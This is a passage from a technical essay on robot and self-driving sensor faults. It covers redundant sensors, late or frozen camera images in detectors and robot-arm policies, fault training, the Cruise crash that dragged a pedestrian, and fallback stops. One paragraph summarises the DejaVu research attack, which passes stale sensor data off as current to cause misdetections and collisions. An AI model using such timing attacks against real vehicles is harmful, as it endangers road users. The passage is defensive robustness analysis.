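| Three of five sensors | 0.01 | 100 |

Going from three sensors to five therefore barely changes the figure in the last column. Reducing the shared faults from a tenth to a hundredth would cut the figure for three sensors from 102 to 13. An engineer with money for two more sensors might do better to spend it on a separate power supply, or on updating the software one sensor at a time.

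Two extra lidars would probably not have saved the MK30s. Both drones failed within minutes of each other, as one would expect if the update caused the fault, and the update would presumably have affected three lidars on one drone in the same way. A squat switch is less exposed to these causes, because rain does not push it in and a change to the lidar software does not affect it. However, a fault in the program that counts the votes could still defeat all three sensors.

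Sensors can also fail together more often than their average fault rates suggest. Suppose heavy rain falls during 1% of flights, each of three sensors fails in a tenth of those flights, and none ever fails in dry weather. Each sensor's overall fault probability is still 0.001. In heavy rain, however, the chance that at least two fail is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

which comes to 280 in a million over all flights. That is more than 90 times the figure for independent faults, even though in this example one sensor's failure in the rain makes no other failure more likely. An engineer who measured each sensor's fault rate separately would not discover this. The sensors have to go through the same bad weather together, and the engineer has to count how often they fail at the same time.

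### When one sensor is late

Musk's claim that an extra sensor can reduce safety gets some support from Zoox's own research. As Fan and colleagues found, camera images only 100 milliseconds old made their detector miss most of the pedestrians it would otherwise have found. They also measured its false detections. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

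where recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. With late images, the detector's recall was 5.7% and its precision 7.1%, which gives an F1 score of 6.3%. The table compares this with the other conditions.

| Condition | Pedestrians | Cars | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors current, ordinary training | 28.2% | 52.8% | 32.1% |
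| Camera 100 ms late, ordinary training | 6.3% | 36.6% | 14.1% |
| Camera 100 ms late, trained on stale data | 26.8% | 52.1% | 32.1% |
| Camera ignored, ordinary training | 30.1% | 52.9% | 30.9% |

The bottom row shows that the detector scored at least as well on pedestrians and cars without the camera as with current images. The camera helped it find more cars but also produced more false detections, and the two effects cancelled out in the score. So this detector gained little from the camera when it worked, but late images did it a lot of harm. This result doesn't support driving by camera alone, because Zoox's detector could do without the camera, and Fan and colleagues report that ignoring the lidar did much more damage.

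Their remedy has two parts. The first is an extra input for every lidar and radar point, the time offset:

offset = capture time of the image − measurement time of the point.

Zoox triggers each camera as the rotating lidar sweeps across its field of view, so the time offset between the image and most lidar points in it is normally close to zero. If the image is one frame late, the offset is about −0.1 seconds. The software already uses these times to correct each point for the car's own motion, but not for the motion of other objects. A pedestrian walking at 1.6 metres a second moves 16 cm in 0.1 seconds. The network can learn to account for such a shift if it receives the offset as an input.

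The second part of the remedy is to train the network on mismatched data. To make each altered example, the software shifts the camera's correct capture time by a random amount of up to 0.1 seconds in either direction and fetches the nearest image. Zoox's cameras take ten images a second, so about half the time this is the image before or after the correct one. Fan and colleagues alter the radar's timing separately. They needed only about one altered example for every 80 normal ones. With one for every five, the detector performed worse on both current and late data, probably because it learned to allow for mismatches that were not there.

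The ordinary detector also received the offset, but it was trained only on matching data. Fan and colleagues did not test a detector trained on mismatched data without the offset, so it is unclear whether the offset is necessary. The offset may even have contributed to the original failure, because the ordinary detector had never received offsets near −0.1 seconds during training.

For use on the road, Fan and colleagues recommend that the detector keep using a late sensor up to a limit, for example 150 milliseconds, and ignore it beyond that. At ten images a second, the detector would accept an image that is one frame late and reject one that is two frames late. The limit is a sensible suggestion, but they tested only a delay of 100 milliseconds. Even at that delay, ignoring the camera gave a better score for pedestrians than using the late images (30.1% against 26.8%), though using them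 was better for cyclists. Waiting for the late sensor would avoid the mismatch, but all the data would then be old, and the car could wait forever if the camera had failed.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) reports similar effects in publicly available models. The attack, called DejaVu, makes old sensor data pass for current data. Delaying the lidar by a single frame lowered the detection score for cars by up to 88.5%. Delaying the camera by three frames lowered the accuracy of a car-tracking program by 73%. In a driving simulator, such delays led to collisions and to braking for obstacles that were not there.

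These detectors depended mostly on the lidar, while the tracker depended mostly on the camera. Zoox's detector also relies mainly on lidar, but it performed much worse when the camera data was late, possibly because it arranges the lidar points by their position in the camera image. A late image would then affect how it interprets everything else. Engineers therefore need to delay each sensor in turn and measure the result, rather than assume that a delay in the less important one is harmless.

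The 88.5% figure is the worst case, and some of it may reflect strict scoring. Benchmarks often count a car as found only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 70% of their combined volume. If a car 4 metres long moves 1 metre forward, its old and new boxes share only 3 of the 5 metres they cover together, or 60%. A car scored as missed may therefore have been detected a metre behind its true position, which is a much smaller error than not detecting it.

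A camera-only car can have this problem too. A late camera misplaces moving objects whether or not the car also has a lidar. Such a car also has several cameras, and one can be late while the others are current. The robot arm in *LIBERO-VPro* had only cameras, and it failed most of the time when one of the two supplied old images. Removing the lidar and radar removes some possible mismatches, but the software still has to track when each camera took its image.

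### Deciding which sensor wins

How a robot should resolve a disagreement between sensors depends on what they measure. For a quantity such as altitude, the middle value is a better choice than the average when one sensor may be badly wrong. If three sensors give 66, 65 and 0 metres, the middle value is 65 metres, while the average is about 44 metres, which is far from the truth. As long as only one of the three is wrong, the middle value is always within the range of the two correct readings.

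Taking the middle value fails if two sensors are wrong in the same way, and a shared delay can cause this. Suppose a stationary truck is 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres a second. The camera and radar send their data through the same overloaded computer, so both readings arrive 0.25 seconds late and put the truck at 65 metres. The lidar correctly gives 60 metres, but the middle of the three values is 65.

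With only two sensors, a disagreement does not show which one to trust, so engineers have to choose a rule by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose a car's camera and radar each miss one obstacle in a hundred, independently. The camera causes one needless stop in 1,000 hours of driving, and the radar causes five.

| Rule | Missed obstacles in 10,000 | Needless stops in 1,000 hours |
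|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 100 | 1 |
| Brake if either detects an obstacle | 1 | 6 |
| Brake only if both detect it | 199 | almost none |

Musk is right that a second sensor can make a car less safe. Under the last rule, the car misses twice as many obstacles as it would with the camera alone. Under the middle rule, it misses almost none, but it brakes when nothing is there six times as often, which is a hazard when another car is close behind. A car can make this tradeoff less severe by slowing gently when only one sensor detects something and braking hard when both do. Removing the radar ends the disagreement, but the car still misses 100 obstacles in 10,000 and has no other sensor that could detect them.

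Cutting the drone's motors at 66 metres destroys it, while leaving them on after a landing only wastes some battery power and keeps the propellers dangerous for a little longer. A cautious designer might therefore let the motors stop only when all three sensors register a landing. If each sensor misses one landing in a thousand, the motors would keep running after about three landings in a thousand, and a remote operator could then switch them off.

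An added sensor is most likely to help if it fails for different reasons from the robot's existing sensors, if the software records when each reading was taken, and if engineers have decided in advance what the robot will do when readings conflict. For the arm that moves cups, a contact sensor in the gripper would meet all three conditions. It works in the dark and does not depend on the camera's driver. The arm can read it in the same 20-millisecond control step as its joint angles. Engineers can also set a simple rule that the arm lifts only when the sensor registers a cup between the fingers, and otherwise opens the gripper and tries again.

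A second overhead camera would probably help less, even if it cost more. It would have the same lighting as the first camera and probably the same driver and computer, so a single crash could freeze both images. If its images arrived 0.1 seconds later than the first camera's and the software treated them as simultaneous, the two cameras' measured positions for every cup on the moving belt would differ by 2.5 cm, even with nothing broken.

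## Does training for one fault protect against others?

If one of a robot arm's two cameras fails, the other helps only if the policy can work with a single view. Engineers can prepare a policy for this by adding faults to its training data, but they cannot add every possible fault, so the training is much more useful if it also protects against faults it left out. Tests so far suggest that training on one fault gives some protection against other faults of the same camera, but almost none against faults of a different camera.

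### Black and frozen images

Suh and colleagues compared the effects of a black camera image and a frozen one on two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They trained each model once with proprioception and once without. In the LIBERO simulator, each policy received images from a scene camera, which views the whole table, and a wrist camera on the arm. In each test, one of the two cameras failed and stayed that way until the attempt ended. The table gives the success rates for faults present from the start of an attempt, with 450 attempts per setting.

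| Policy | No fault | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | 93.1% | 28.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 without | 94.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T with proprioception | 98.7% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T without | 97.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A frozen image was always at least as harmful as a black one, and a fault in the wrist camera was always worse than the same fault in the scene camera. Another test by Suh and colleagues helps explain why the wrist camera is important. They gave the policies pairs of images in which the target had moved 3 cm in only one view, and compared the change in the commanded movement with the change when both views showed the shift. With the hand within 6 cm of the target, π0.5 typically made 87% of the full change when only the wrist image showed the shift,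 and 3% when only the scene image did. At 24 to 40 cm, the figures were 61% and 38%.

A frozen wrist camera did much less harm once the gripper had closed. On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, π0.5 never succeeded when the wrist camera froze at the start, but succeeded in 69.3% of attempts when it froze after the gripper had closed. When the scene camera froze, the success rate was 2.7% at the start and 6.7% after the gripper had closed. A likely reason is that the wrist camera moves with the hand, so a held object looks much the same throughout the move, while a frozen scene image still shows the hand where it closed.

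### Similar success rates, different dangers

Suh and colleagues also recorded how often the arm touched objects other than its target, moved one of them by more than 2 cm, or exceeded a joint's speed limit. They counted how often it dropped the target and how often contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least five control steps (a quarter of a second).

When π0.5 had a wrist fault from the start, the arm moved other objects in 5.3% of attempts with a black image and 42.7% with a frozen one. Sustained high force occurred in none of the attempts with a black image and 36% of those with a frozen one. The success rates, 21.3% and 0%, are a poor guide to these differences. The comparison is slightly unfair because some attempts with a black image succeeded, and a successful attempt ends early, leaving less time for accidents. This problem doesn't affect the policies without proprioception,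 which almost never succeeded under either fault. The table gives the share of attempts with each outcome, first for a black wrist image and then for a frozen one.

| Policy | Success | Sustained high force | Joint too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | 21.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 36.0% | 0.0% / 38.0% |
| π0.5 without | 0.0% / 0.7% | 2.0% / 30.0% | 21.3% / 65.3% |
| GR00T with proprioception | 8.0% / 0.0% | 3.3% / 28.0% | 3.3% / 82.0% |
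| GR00T without | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 33.3% | 18.0% / 90.0% |

For π0.5 with proprioception, the commanded movements had almost the same average size under both wrist faults. Their direction is a more likely cause of the contact forces under the frozen image than their size, because the policy keeps computing movements for a scene that has changed, as in the frozen reach towards the cup. The simulator records the largest contact force anywhere on the arm, including where the arm presses against itself, so 36% is not the rate at which the arm would press on a person.

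A robot that is already holding an object is more likely to drop it when the wrist image goes black than when it freezes. When the image went black after the gripper had closed, the policies without proprioception dropped the target in 28.7% (π0.5) and 42.7% (GR00T) of attempts, compared with 6.7% for both when the image froze. For the policies with proprioception, the two faults differed by only three or four drops in 150 attempts, which could be chance. Which fault is worse therefore depends partly on the task. An arm carrying hot oil may be safer with a frozen wrist image, while an arm reaching between glasses may be safer with a black one.

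### What body measurements can replace

Proprioception helped most when an image was missing. When the wrist image was black from the start, proprioception raised success on the Spatial tasks from 0% to 21.3% for π0.5 and from 0% to 8.0% for GR00T. When the wrist image was frozen, success stayed near zero with or without proprioception, and π0.5's arm touched other objects more often with it, in 19.5% of control steps compared with 12.6%.

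Suh and colleagues tested what proprioception can replace by hiding parts of the scene from one camera while leaving them physically in place. When they hid the arm and the palm of the gripper from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of attempts without proprioception and 63.3% with it. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, it succeeded in 2.7% of attempts with or without proprioception, even though the scene camera still showed the objects. Proprioception can replace a view of the hand, but it contains no information about where the objects are.

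Sawada and Kasahara (2026) found a different weakness in *PredVLA*, a much smaller policy. PredVLA predicts its own image features and joint readings, then uses the prediction errors to correct its internal state, somewhat as a Kalman filter does. When they replaced half of its recent images with images from an unrelated attempt, success fell by less than five points in each of three groups of tasks. Replacing only a quarter of its recent body measurements in the same way lowered success by 5.7 points on the Spatial tasks, 4.4 on the Goal tasks and 49.7 on the Object tasks.

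On the Object tasks, ignoring the body measurements completely lowered the success rate by only 14.2 points, so false measurements did far more harm than missing ones. With no sensor data at all, PredVLA still succeeded in 78.1% of attempts. This result is probably due as much to LIBERO as to PredVLA, since a memorised movement can succeed only if objects start in nearly the same places every time.

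The two studies used different faults, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Their models also use sensor data differently. π0.5 computes each action chunk directly from the latest images, while PredVLA continues from its own prediction and uses the sensors only to correct it. The sensor that one policy depends on most therefore may not be the most important one for another. Suh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which relying on proprioception made policies learn less from their images.

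### The same faults on a real arm

Suh and colleagues repeated the tests with π0.5 on a WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. They ran ten trials per condition, with faults present from the start. With proprioception, the arm succeeded in all ten trials without a fault, nine with a black scene image, five with a frozen scene image and none with either wrist fault. Without proprioception, it also failed every trial with a scene fault.

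As in the simulator, wrist faults were worse than scene faults, and accidents happened even in some successful trials. In two of the nine successful trials with a black scene image, the arm touched something other than the block. But the real arm coped much better with scene faults than the simulated one did, perhaps because its policy had to learn only one task. The difference between nine successes and five could be due to chance.

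Freezing brought the arm's joints closer to their limits in simulation, but did not do so consistently on the real arm. The real arm's control software restricted the size of each movement and kept the joints one degree inside their built-in limits, which may have hidden part of the effect. When the wrist image was black, proprioception kept the joints farther from their limits, although the arm never completed the task. In a typical trial, the closest a joint came to its limit was about 10 degrees with proprioception and 0.4 degrees without it.

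### Training with black images

An engineer can black out a camera in some training examples and leave the correct action unchanged. Suh and colleagues did this in 20% of the examples. When they trained π0.5 on faults in either camera, they blacked out each camera in 10% of the examples, never both at once. The table gives success rates on the Spatial tasks for policies with proprioception.

| Model | Black images in training | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
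|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | none | 22.0% | 2.7% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | scene | 94.0% | 53.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | wrist | 16.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 30.0% |
| π0.5 | either | 85.7% | 12.7% | 68.3% | 8.7% |
| GR00T | none | 44.7% | 7.3% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| GR00T | scene | 99.3% | 58.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| GR00T | wrist | 34.7% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| GR00T | either | 96.0% | 7.3% | 88.0% | 0.0% |

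Training with black images gave π0.5 some protection against frozen images from the same camera. Its success rate rose from 2.7% to 53.0% when the scene camera's image froze and from 0% to 30.0% when the wrist camera's did. GR00T improved about as much with a frozen scene image but not at all with a frozen wrist image. On two other groups of tasks, it succeeded in only 6.0% and 0.7% of attempts with a frozen wrist image after the same training.

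Training with faults in one camera did not protect against faults in the other, and sometimes made performance worse. On one group of tasks, training GR00T with black wrist images lowered its success rate with a frozen scene image from 20.7% to 3.3%, probably because the policy learned to depend more on the scene camera.

Training with faults in both cameras removed much of the protection against freezing. When π0.5 was trained with 10% of scene images black and normal wrist images, it succeeded in 34.3% of attempts with a frozen scene image. Adding black wrist images to the training reduced the success rate to 12.7%. A plausible explanation is that a policy trained with only one faulty camera can learn to rely less on that camera in general, which also helps when it freezes. If either camera can go black, the policy has to keep using both and learn to ignore black images, so it still uses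 a frozen one. This is a problem because engineers usually don't know in advance which camera will fail.

The network's attention supports only part of this explanation. After the training, π0.5 gave more weight to the working camera when the other went black. But when Suh and colleagues imposed similar attention weights on a policy without this training, its success rate with a black scene image rose only from 22.0% to 26.7%. Copying the trained policy's vision-language backbone into that policy raised the rate to 90.0%, so the important changes are somewhere in the backbone.

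Training that improved success did not reduce every danger. With a frozen scene image, scene training cut the share of attempts in which π0.5 moved other objects from 25.3% to 6.0%. But with a frozen wrist image and no proprioception, wrist training made excessive joint speeds rarer while increasing the share of control steps in which the arm touched other objects from 5.9% to 10.0%.

Training on old images helped less with frozen images than training on black images did, even though old images seem the better preparation. Suh and colleagues continued training the released π0.5 policy with some images from 8 to 40 frames earlier. Success with a frozen scene image rose from 0% to 7.3%, while success with a frozen wrist image stayed at 0%. The comparison with black images is not quite fair, because only 5.7% of the training examples contained an old image. An image that freezes at the start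 can also be more than 200 control steps old by the end of an attempt, far older than any in training, and policies often do worse when delays are longer than those they were trained on.

In a smaller test, the policy also received an input that marked each image as current or old. It succeeded in 5 of 50 attempts with a frozen wrist image, compared with 1 of 50 when trained on old images without the marker. The difference could be chance, but the policy never succeeded when the marker falsely labelled the frozen images as current.

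### Replacing a faulty image with an average

Retraining a large policy takes time, so Suh and colleagues also tried a repair that leaves the network unchanged. A VLA model converts each image into features, lists of numbers that represent patches of the image. Suh and colleagues averaged these features over 2,550 normal images, separately for each camera and patch. When an image is completely black or exactly repeats the previous one, the policy receives the averages in place of that image's features.

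The table gives the success rate of π0.5 with proprioception before and after this change, for faults that began at the start or around the grasp.

| Fault | From the start | Around the grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Scene black | 22.7% → 64.7% | 60.7% → 76.7% |
| Scene frozen | 6.0% → 68.0% | 7.3% → 76.7% |
| Wrist black | 23.3% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 50.7% |
| Wrist frozen | 0.0% → 26.0% | 68.7% → 47.3% |

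For the scene camera, the averages protected against freezing better than most of the blackout training did. For the wrist camera, they helped when the freeze came early but did harm when it came around the grasp. At that point a frozen wrist image may still show the object between the fingers, and the average discards this information.

When the scene image was black from the start, the repair also doubled the share of attempts in which the arm moved other objects, from 6.7% to 13.3%. That is ten more attempts out of 150, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image suppresses movement, while the policy may treat the average as a valid view and act on it. But when the image was frozen from the start, the repair reduced both unwanted contact and the movement of other objects.

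The benefit did not fully carry over to GR00T either. Its success rate rose with a frozen scene image but fell with a black one. Completely blocking the faulty camera's features also had mixed results. When the scene image was frozen, blocking raised the released π0.5 policy's success rate from 1.3% to 47.3% but lowered the rate for Suh and colleagues' own trained version from 25.3% to 18.0%.

### Moved cameras, blur and noise

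Most robustness tests use other disturbances. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies while varying the layout of objects, the scene camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image quality. A policy's tolerance of one change was a poor guide to its tolerance of another. The model π0 succeeded in 79.4% of attempts with degraded images but only 15.8% with a different camera viewpoint. For a related model, π0-FAST, the rates were 75.8% and 66.4%.

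Fei and colleagues also blacked out the scene camera for three policies, which still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts. With both cameras black, success fell almost to zero. They conclude that the wrist camera makes a policy more robust. That is true when the lighting changes or the scene camera fails, but they did not black out the wrist camera alone. The later tests with π0.5 and GR00T show that depending on the wrist camera becomes a weakness when that camera fails.

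Scores on these seven changes have since risen considerably. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8%, 2.1 points above π0.5. Yet π0.5 almost always failed with a frozen camera in the tests by Suh and colleagues. The two versions of π0.5 may have been trained differently, but their success rates are about 80 points apart, so a high LIBERO-Plus score is no evidence that a policy can cope with a frozen image.

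Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *La-JEPA* that the benchmark's software added the settings of each disturbance to most of the instructions, so many tests changed the instruction as well as applying the disturbance. Correcting the instructions raised one policy's score by 19 points and left another's unchanged.

Clémente and colleagues' own policy is better evidence that protection can carry over. They trained it with camera dropout, which leaves out one camera's input in some training examples. When only the wrist camera could drop out, the policy succeeded in 11.4% of the tests with a different scene viewpoint and 42.0% of those with degraded images. When either camera could drop out, success rose to 43.8% and 67.1%. Training without the scene camera therefore also helped when that camera worked but had moved. Part of the gain may have come from the larger number of missing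 views in training. In their final policy, which also trained on altered images, removing camera dropout lowered success by only 4.0 points. They did not test a black or frozen camera.

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader set of 17 disturbances of images, instructions, surroundings and actions, and found yet another ranking, with policies most fragile when the actions were noisy. Noise equal to 2.5% of the largest allowed value cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and 5% made it fail completely. The ranking might have been different if the tests had included black or frozen images, because the image disturbances used, such as blur, dead pixels and rotation, leave the current scene at least partly visible.

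Guo and colleagues also tested an earlier method that finds and paints over distracting parts of an image. It improved success by 22.3 points with dead pixels and by 4.0 points on average over all the image disturbances, but did not help with other kinds of disturbance. They therefore train a policy on many disturbances and use an algorithm to select the most harmful ones. This raised π0's average success over all 17 disturbances by 12.6 points. On a real arm with four kinds of disturbance, their policy succeeded 30 percentage points more often than π0 when both had learned from 100 demonstrations.

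For image disturbances, the method trains the policy to give the same action for a clean image and a disturbed one. The policy can learn to do this with a blurred image of a cup, because the image still shows roughly where the cup is. If the image is old, the cup may have moved since, and the policy would then have to get the cup's position from the other camera.

### A memory for missing observations

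A policy with a memory might bridge a gap in its data. In *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025), a separate network keeps a summary of past observations, and the policy chooses its actions from this summary. The simpler of two versions computes

new summary = tanh(A × old summary + B × observation + c),

where training sets A, B and c, and tanh keeps each value between −1 and 1. A missing observation enters as zeros, so the new summary depends only on the old one. A frozen observation is not zero, so it would keep pulling the summary towards the old scene.

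The table compares this version with a policy without memory on three simulated tasks. Each observation had the stated chance of arriving.

| Task | Policy | All arrive | 75% arrive | 50% arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | with memory | 95.0% | 41.0% | 9.0% |
| Slide a plate | without | 46.2% | 18.2% | 1.0% |
| Press a handle | with memory | 82.0% | 54.0% | 7.0% |
| Press a handle | without | 39.3% | 17.2% | 1.0% |
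| Close a drawer | with memory | 54.0% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| Close a drawer | without | 63.5% | 47.5% | 37.3% |

Noronha and Liang claim that MEMBOT keeps 65% to 80% of its peak performance when half the observations are missing. With this version, only the drawer task supports a claim that strong. On the other two tasks, the policy with memory lost more than 90% of its original success. It still did better on them than the policy without memory, but it had also been far better with no observations missing.

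The gaps were also short. When each observation has a 50% chance of arriving, a gap lasts two steps on average, while the black and frozen images in LIBERO lasted until the end of the attempt. The observations were lists of 39 numbers, including object positions, so the tests also don't show whether the method would work with camera images.

### What a single training run can hide

Suh and colleagues trained most of their policies once, but they did two training runs of π0.5 with black scene images. The two resulting policies succeeded in 94.0% and 95.3% of attempts without a fault, and in 45.3% and 60.7% with a frozen scene image. With 150 attempts each, a gap as large as the second would rarely arise by chance if both policies tolerated the frozen image equally well, so the two training runs probably produced different tolerance. The 30.0% for a frozen wrist image comes from a single run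 and could vary as much if the training were repeated.

The success rate without fault training also varied. With a frozen scene image, one version of π0.5 succeeded in 2.7% of attempts and another in 25.3%. The better version came from a separate training run that did not average the network's weights over time. The gain from blackout training would look much smaller if measured against 25.3%.

Suh and colleagues tested all their remedies only in simulation, with one faulty camera at a time. On a real arm, a loose cable might make an image flicker between black and normal, or a crashed computer might freeze both cameras. If both froze, a policy that had learned to rely on the other camera would have no current view. Engineers would also have to repeat the fault tests each time they retrain the policy, because two versions that perform equally well with working cameras can respond very differently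 when one freezes.

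## Is stopping the safe response?

The usual rule is that a robot should stop when it doubts its state estimate. This works well for the arm that moves cups, at least while its gripper is empty. Industrial arms typically have joint brakes that springs push shut and electric power holds open, so a power cut locks the arm as surely as a command does. The base is fixed to the floor, nobody depends on the arm to keep moving, and it can wait for hours until someone comes. Stopping also requires almost no information, since the brakes work whether or not the software has the right position for the cup.

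Robots that travel, balance or carry things lack some of these advantages. So designers have given many of them more complex responses, which have their own risks.

### A car that stopped and then drove on

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and released a redacted copy of the firm's report in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

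The Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both drove across the intersection. A woman had stepped into the far crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Cruise's software tracked her and the Nissan accurately, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. The table counts time from when the Cruise car hit her.

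| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 miles an hour |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres before the point of impact |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
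| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would just have avoided it, but thought a reasonable human driver probably could not have reacted in time. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) puts more weight on the first finding, noting that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had responded as soon as she entered its lane.

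After the impact, the software used the last tracked position of a nearby object to determine which part of the car had been hit. By then, the lidars used for this could no longer detect any of the woman's body except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classified the collision as a side impact.

The car would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but the software treated the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over towards the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but Cruise's map had the lane's edge labelled wrongly, so the software did not recognise the car's position as a place to stop. If the software had correctly identified either the type of impact or the car's lane position, the car would probably have stayed where it was. Instead it stood still for less than a tenth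 of a second, then dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour (3.4 metres a second).

A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped again only because its left rear wheel had turned a different amount from the others. Koopman says it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

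Exponent found no failed sensor or computer, and no software fault in the narrow sense of a malfunctioning program, so a check for broken parts would have passed. Cruise says the findings match its own analysis, but both are based on the company's data. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

### Choosing a fallback takes a state estimate too

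Braking before the impact required the software only to detect that something occupied the road ahead. Pulling over safely afterwards required correct estimates of the woman's position, the edge of the lane and the space under the car. The software had the woman's position and the lane edge wrong, and it had a poor view of the space under the car. Robots other than Cruise's have the same problem, because their software chooses a fallback manoeuvre when something has gone wrong, which is also when its state estimate is least reliable.

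Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the response to a collision depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

Koopman would go further and not let the car move until the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be under the car, is unambiguous. He also thinks the car should have waited briefly for remote help. Cruise's remote staff were connected to its video and sound within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after it first stopped, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the hood. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded Cruise cars blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to design them to clear the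 road quickly.

### What "minimal risk condition" means

The pullover was supposed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, an engineering document that defines levels of driving automation. Several US states require driverless cars to be able to reach such a condition if their system fails. As Koopman points out, the risk need not be the lowest possible, and SAE J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

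The definition covers quite different stops. Cruise sorted faults into five "degraded states", each with its own response.

| State | Driving ability left | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full, with a harmless fault | Finish the day's work |
| 2 | Full, perhaps under stricter limits | Finish the trip, then return for repair |
| 3 | At risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Main system partly lost, backup takes over | Slow gradually and steer out of intersections and other risky places |
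| 5 | Main system lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

The manoeuvre becomes simpler as the car loses abilities, which is sensible because simpler manoeuvres need less information. But the simplest one leaves the car in the most dangerous place. A car parked at the kerb and a car stopped in the middle lane of a fast road can both be in a minimal risk condition.

The table also covers only malfunctions that the car detects. The Cruise car was in none of these states just before the crash, because all its equipment was working.

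### Machines that stay dangerous when they stop

A drone with propellers falls if it cuts its power in mid-air, as Amazon's two drones did. The closest it can come to stopping is to hover, which requires measuring its height and drift. If it measures drift with a downward-facing camera and the image freezes, the software registers no movement while a breeze carries the drone away. At 2 metres a second, it would drift 20 metres in ten seconds. It could instead land at once, but only if the ground below is clear. A fixed-wing aeroplane can't hover, so it has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land.

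Walking robots have a similar problem, because most of them need power to keep their balance. If a 1.7-metre humanoid toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. A real one would probably buckle at the knees, but it could still injure anyone beside it. A controlled crouch would be safer, but it requires working balance sensors and a few moments of power.

No published ISO standard yet covers this hazard for industrial robots. According to the original proposal for one, listed by the British standards body BSI, the standards for industrial arms and driverless trucks leave out robots that actively balance. ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO listed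 it as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 it was a committee draft under consultation, with at least one formal vote still ahead.

Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It does not cover household robots or, like ISO 10218-2, dangerous loads. A second part will cover how companies install these robots for particular jobs.

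An arm that is carrying something is less safe to stop than an empty one. Its brakes hold the joints but not the load, and a suction gripper may let go when its pump loses power. Stopping sharply also strains the grip. If an arm moving at 1 metre a second stops in a tenth of a second, the load pulls sideways with about as much force as its weight. The policy may also open the gripper at the wrong moment, since some VLA models dropped objects more often when the wrist camera went black. A stop should keep the gripper closed while the joints brake, and should preferably happen when the load is not above a person. Locked brakes can also keep someone's hand trapped if the arm has pinned it against a table.

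### Robotaxis in a power cut

A car can stop without falling over, but it may then block the road for other people. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for help at once that requests backed up, and some cars were left standing in streets that were already jammed.

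Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably also a count of stoppages, because Waymo had somewhat more than 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, according to Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Dividing the stoppages by the crossings would not give a failure rate, because some cars may have been stuck behind others.

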